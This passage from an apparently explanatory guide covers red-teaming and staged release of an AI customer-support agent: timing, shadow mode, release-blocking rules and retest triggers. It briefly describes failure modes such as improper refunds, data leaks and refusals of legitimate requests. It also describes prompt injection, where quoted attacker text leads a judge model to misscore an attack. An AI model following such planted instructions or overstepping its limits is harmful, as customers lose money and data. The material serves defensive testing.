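Interviews suggest that many teams don't follow the advice on timing. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of generative AI red-teamers, eleven described joining after developers had built the software, and four described joining just before public release. The study calls this treating red-teaming as "the last pass". Development is usually complete by then, so a finding can mean expensive rework. Some testers also had little freedom to choose what they tried. One, invited by a government to test its chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords to check. A support agent could pass that sort of test and still send refunds to strangers, because it can take harmful actions without using a forbidden word.

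*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, finds the same pressures in work on bias. Practitioners said that unreasonable deadlines often left them time for only surface-level bias checks, and many of the studies describe leaders resisting safety work that would cost money or delay a launch. Bias checks differ from attack tests, but teams have to fit both into the same days before a launch.

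*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that instructions for human red-teamers allowed anywhere from 30 minutes to two weeks for testing. If each attempt on the support agent takes three minutes, including checking the logs, 300 attempts take 15 hours. At that rate, a 30-minute session covers ten attempts, which is not enough to try each of the 15 cells in the shop's grid once.

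These studies rely on what people chose to tell interviewers, and people at companies that test early and fix everything may have had less to complain about. Researchers also struggle to get interviews inside companies. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) invited 16 industry practitioners to be interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, and only 3 agreed. Of their 22 interviewees, 15 were PhD students and 19 worked on single-message attacks. Their answers help show how researchers build test lists, which teams like the shop's may then borrow, but reveal little about how a product team behaves in the week before a launch. None of these studies establishes how many findings companies leave unfixed.

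*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) offers better evidence about ordinary product teams, combining 20 case studies with a survey of 86 practitioners with systems in use. It found that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models instead of training their own, so most of them, like the shop, have to fix problems in the harness. Human evaluation was the main method for 74%. That figure covers evaluation in general, not attack testing, but it suggests a practical difficulty with retesting. If people have to read every answer, testing a small change takes nearly as much work as testing the whole product, and a busy team will probably skip it. Scoring by payment records and mail logs reduces the work enough to make retesting practical.

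### A fixed test or continuous testing

A fixed test of a known version before release forces a decision and produces a record that the shop can compare with the next one. It also comes before any customer has lost money or had an address disclosed, which matters because the shop can only sometimes recover a refund and can't make a disclosed address secret again.

Supporters of continuous testing reply that this record soon goes out of date. The hosting company may change the model, a colleague may edit the help pages, and attackers will learn new techniques. Testers also write their attacks before they have seen how real customers talk to the agent. These supporters argue that a large campaign before release mostly creates a false sense of security, and that the money would be better spent on monitoring and frequent small tests.

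A weakness of continuous testing, which its supporters tend to understate, is that nobody has to act on the results. Suppose a scanner sends 1,500 attacks every night and its scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. The team gets about 15 false alarms a day and will soon stop reading them. Monitoring also finds some failures only after they happen, which may be tolerable for a rude answer but not for a leak of customers' data.

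The case for testing before release is therefore stronger when the harm is serious and hard to undo, and the case for continuous testing is stronger when the harm depends on wording and on what customers ask. The shop faces both kinds of harm, so it needs a fixed round of tests before the agent handles real money or records, and smaller tests afterwards, with a rule for which results require switching something off. OpenAI also tests before release and, according to 日本時事新聞, later looks for misuse across accounts and investigates safeguard failures even when they caused no harm.

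### Releasing in stages

Between the tests and a full release, the agent can run on real inputs with its actions blocked, which engineers often call shadow mode. For example, when a customer writes to the shop, an employee answers as usual. The harness gives the same message to the agent, but replaces the refund and email tools with substitutes that record each call and return a realistic result. The agent can still look up orders, within the customer's permissions. Web requests can carry data out, so the harness needs to block them or return a saved copy of the page.

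The shop then compares what the agent would have done with what the employee did. If the agent would have refunded $80 and the employee refused, someone reads the case. The employee may have been wrong. Such cases are useful either way because they show where the refund policy is unclear.

Shadow mode works better for email than for chat, because after the first message the customer is replying to the employee and the agent's replies no longer fit the conversation. Shadow mode also reveals very little about determined attackers, who get no feedback from an agent they can't see. A thousand ordinary emails without an improper refund suggest that the agent handles ordinary email safely, but the shop shouldn't count them as failed attacks. The recorded conversations contain real personal data, so they need restricted access and a deletion date.

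Next, the agent serves a few customers. The harness should pick them at random, because volunteers may be unusually patient or curious. If 5% of the 2,000 orders within the refund period belong to this group, the agent's maximum payout under the $100 limit falls from $200,000 to $10,000. This protects against accidents better than against fraud, because an attacker who opens 20 accounts has a 64% chance of reaching the agent through at least one of them (1 − 0.95^20). A low daily cap and staff approval for every refund give more protection at this stage, and the shop can relax them as evidence accumulates.

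### An illustrative schedule for the support agent

The times below are illustrative and assume a small team, a handful of tools and two or three testers. Another product might need much more time.

| Step | Time | Work | What the team needs before going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the candidate models | 2 days, before choosing one | Try canaries, personas and plain requests to break the shop's rules, using the settings planned for release | A list of weaknesses that the harness must contain |
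| Test each tool as it is added | Half a day per tool | Have a script make forbidden and legitimate calls | Every forbidden call fails and the legitimate ones work |
| Freeze the build | 1 day | Record the model version, host, settings, prompt, tools, code and help pages | A colleague can rebuild the same version |
| Run the full campaign | 5 days | Cover the grid with a scanner, automated search and human testers | No blank cells for refunds or customer data |
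| Fix | 5 days | Repair the causes, then freeze a new build | Each finding has a fix or a named person who accepts it |
| Retest with new attacks | 3 days | Replay old attacks several times, rerun the grid and let testers look for new ones | Complete results for the new build |
| Decide | Half a day | Compare the results with rules written before the campaign | A signed decision |
| Run with actions blocked | 2 weeks | Compare the agent's intended actions with those of staff | Someone has explained every disagreement over money or data |
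| Serve a few customers | 4 weeks | Keep a low daily cap and staff approval for refunds | A second signed decision, to open the agent to everyone |

The two early steps are meant to avoid the last-pass problem. If a script shows, on the day the refund tool is finished, that the tool accepts a delivery date from the model without checking it, a programmer can correct the fault in an hour. By the time the full campaign finds the same fault, three other features may depend on it. The programmers also learn from the probe of candidate models which rules cannot stay in the system prompt, even if the shop still chooses the cheap model.

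The schedule takes about three working weeks from the freeze to the decision, with five of those days set aside for fixing because the test may find problems. Fixing creates a new version, so strictly speaking the first pass ends in a decision not to release, and the retest is a second pass. The retest has to cover the whole grid, because a sentence added to stop false promises can easily make the agent more willing to do something else. At least one person in the retest should not have worked on the fixes, because people who have just repaired something tend to test the repair they had in mind.

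### Who may block the release, and on what grounds

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject these recommendations, even if testers support them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

A company with ten employees has no board committee to hear the testers' findings, and the owner who hears them may have promised a launch date. One workable arrangement is to agree in advance on a short list of findings that allow the lead tester to block the release alone. The owner can lift the block only by changing the product and having it retested. The owner decides about all other findings and signs the decision. The manager responsible for the launch date gives evidence about the cost of delay but has no vote. If the company hires outside testers, it pays them the same whatever they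 find.

These findings always block the release:

- A scripted call gets past a limit on refunds, recipients or access to records.
- A canary from one customer's order reaches anyone else.
- A working credential appears in any output.
- A serious harm has only the system prompt or a judge model standing in its way.
- The logs can't show whether an attack succeeded, or the off switch doesn't work.

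One occurrence is enough, because each of these is a fault in the harness that an attacker can exploit again. The fourth item follows Serpa and colleagues' advice to put deterministic checks on consequential actions. They also warn against letting a language model make an important decision alone, since the material it reads may contain instructions aimed at it. The shop should not approve a release on a judge's score alone for the same reason, because an answer that quotes an attacker's message passes that message to the judge, which might then follow it and mark the attack as a failure.

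How serious other findings are depends on how often they occur and how much harm they do. These findings include unauthorised promises, personas that change the agent's tone but not its actions, leaks of a system prompt that contains no secrets, and refusals of legitimate requests. They also include forbidden calls that the code blocked, because a sharp rise in these means the system depends more on the code's checks. The owner sets a limit for each type of finding before the campaign. For example, the shop might accept a false discount in at most 1 of 100 attacked conversations, provided that staff must confirm any discount before it takes effect. It might also require the agent to complete 95% of the harmless tasks. Both numbers are business judgements, and another shop could reasonably choose differently.

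The release decision should depend on how easily a failure occurs as well as how often. NVIDIA notes that a harm produced by a single sentence often causes more concern than one that takes a long and complicated conversation. If the only false discount in 100 conversations came from a customer who simply asked for one, ordinary customers will find it within days, and the owner has good reason to delay the release even though the failure rate is within the limit.

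When the owner accepts a known fault, the record should name the fault, the person who accepted it and the measure that limits the damage. It should also give the date the acceptance expires, because temporary exceptions without one tend to become permanent.

### What makes an old result expire

Once the agent is live, changes will keep arriving, and most don't justify repeating the whole campaign. The retest triggers below are again illustrative.

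| Retest trigger | Minimum test |
|---|---|
| New model, model version, host or reasoning setting | A full pass, including new attacks |
| Edited system prompt or tool description | The scanner on the whole grid, the harmless tasks, and a person reading the promises |
| New tool or wider permission | Scripted calls to that tool, alone and in combination with others, then every row of the grid it can affect |
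| New source of outside text | A new column in the grid |
| Change to the framework, a filter or the chat window | Scripted calls, plus tests of links, images and forged turns |
| New published technique, or an incident | That technique in every cell where it makes sense |
| Six months without any other trigger | A fresh human campaign |

The hardest trigger to notice is an unannounced change of model, because the shop's logs may show nothing unusual. The shop can use the cheap model's known weaknesses to detect such a change by sending the bare model the same 50 requests for a canary each day, with the same settings. If the model normally reveals the canary in about 20 of them and the attempts are independent, chance alone would produce fewer than 10 or more than 30 leaks on only about one day in several hundred. A result outside that range is a reason to ask the host what has changed and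 to start a retest, even if the model now leaks less.

After a trigger, the shop can sometimes keep the agent online by returning it to an earlier stage, with staff approving every refund and the agent barred from replying to strangers' email, until the new test results are in. The shop should check in advance that this reduced mode works, because a host may withdraw the old model version at short notice, before anyone has time to test its replacement.
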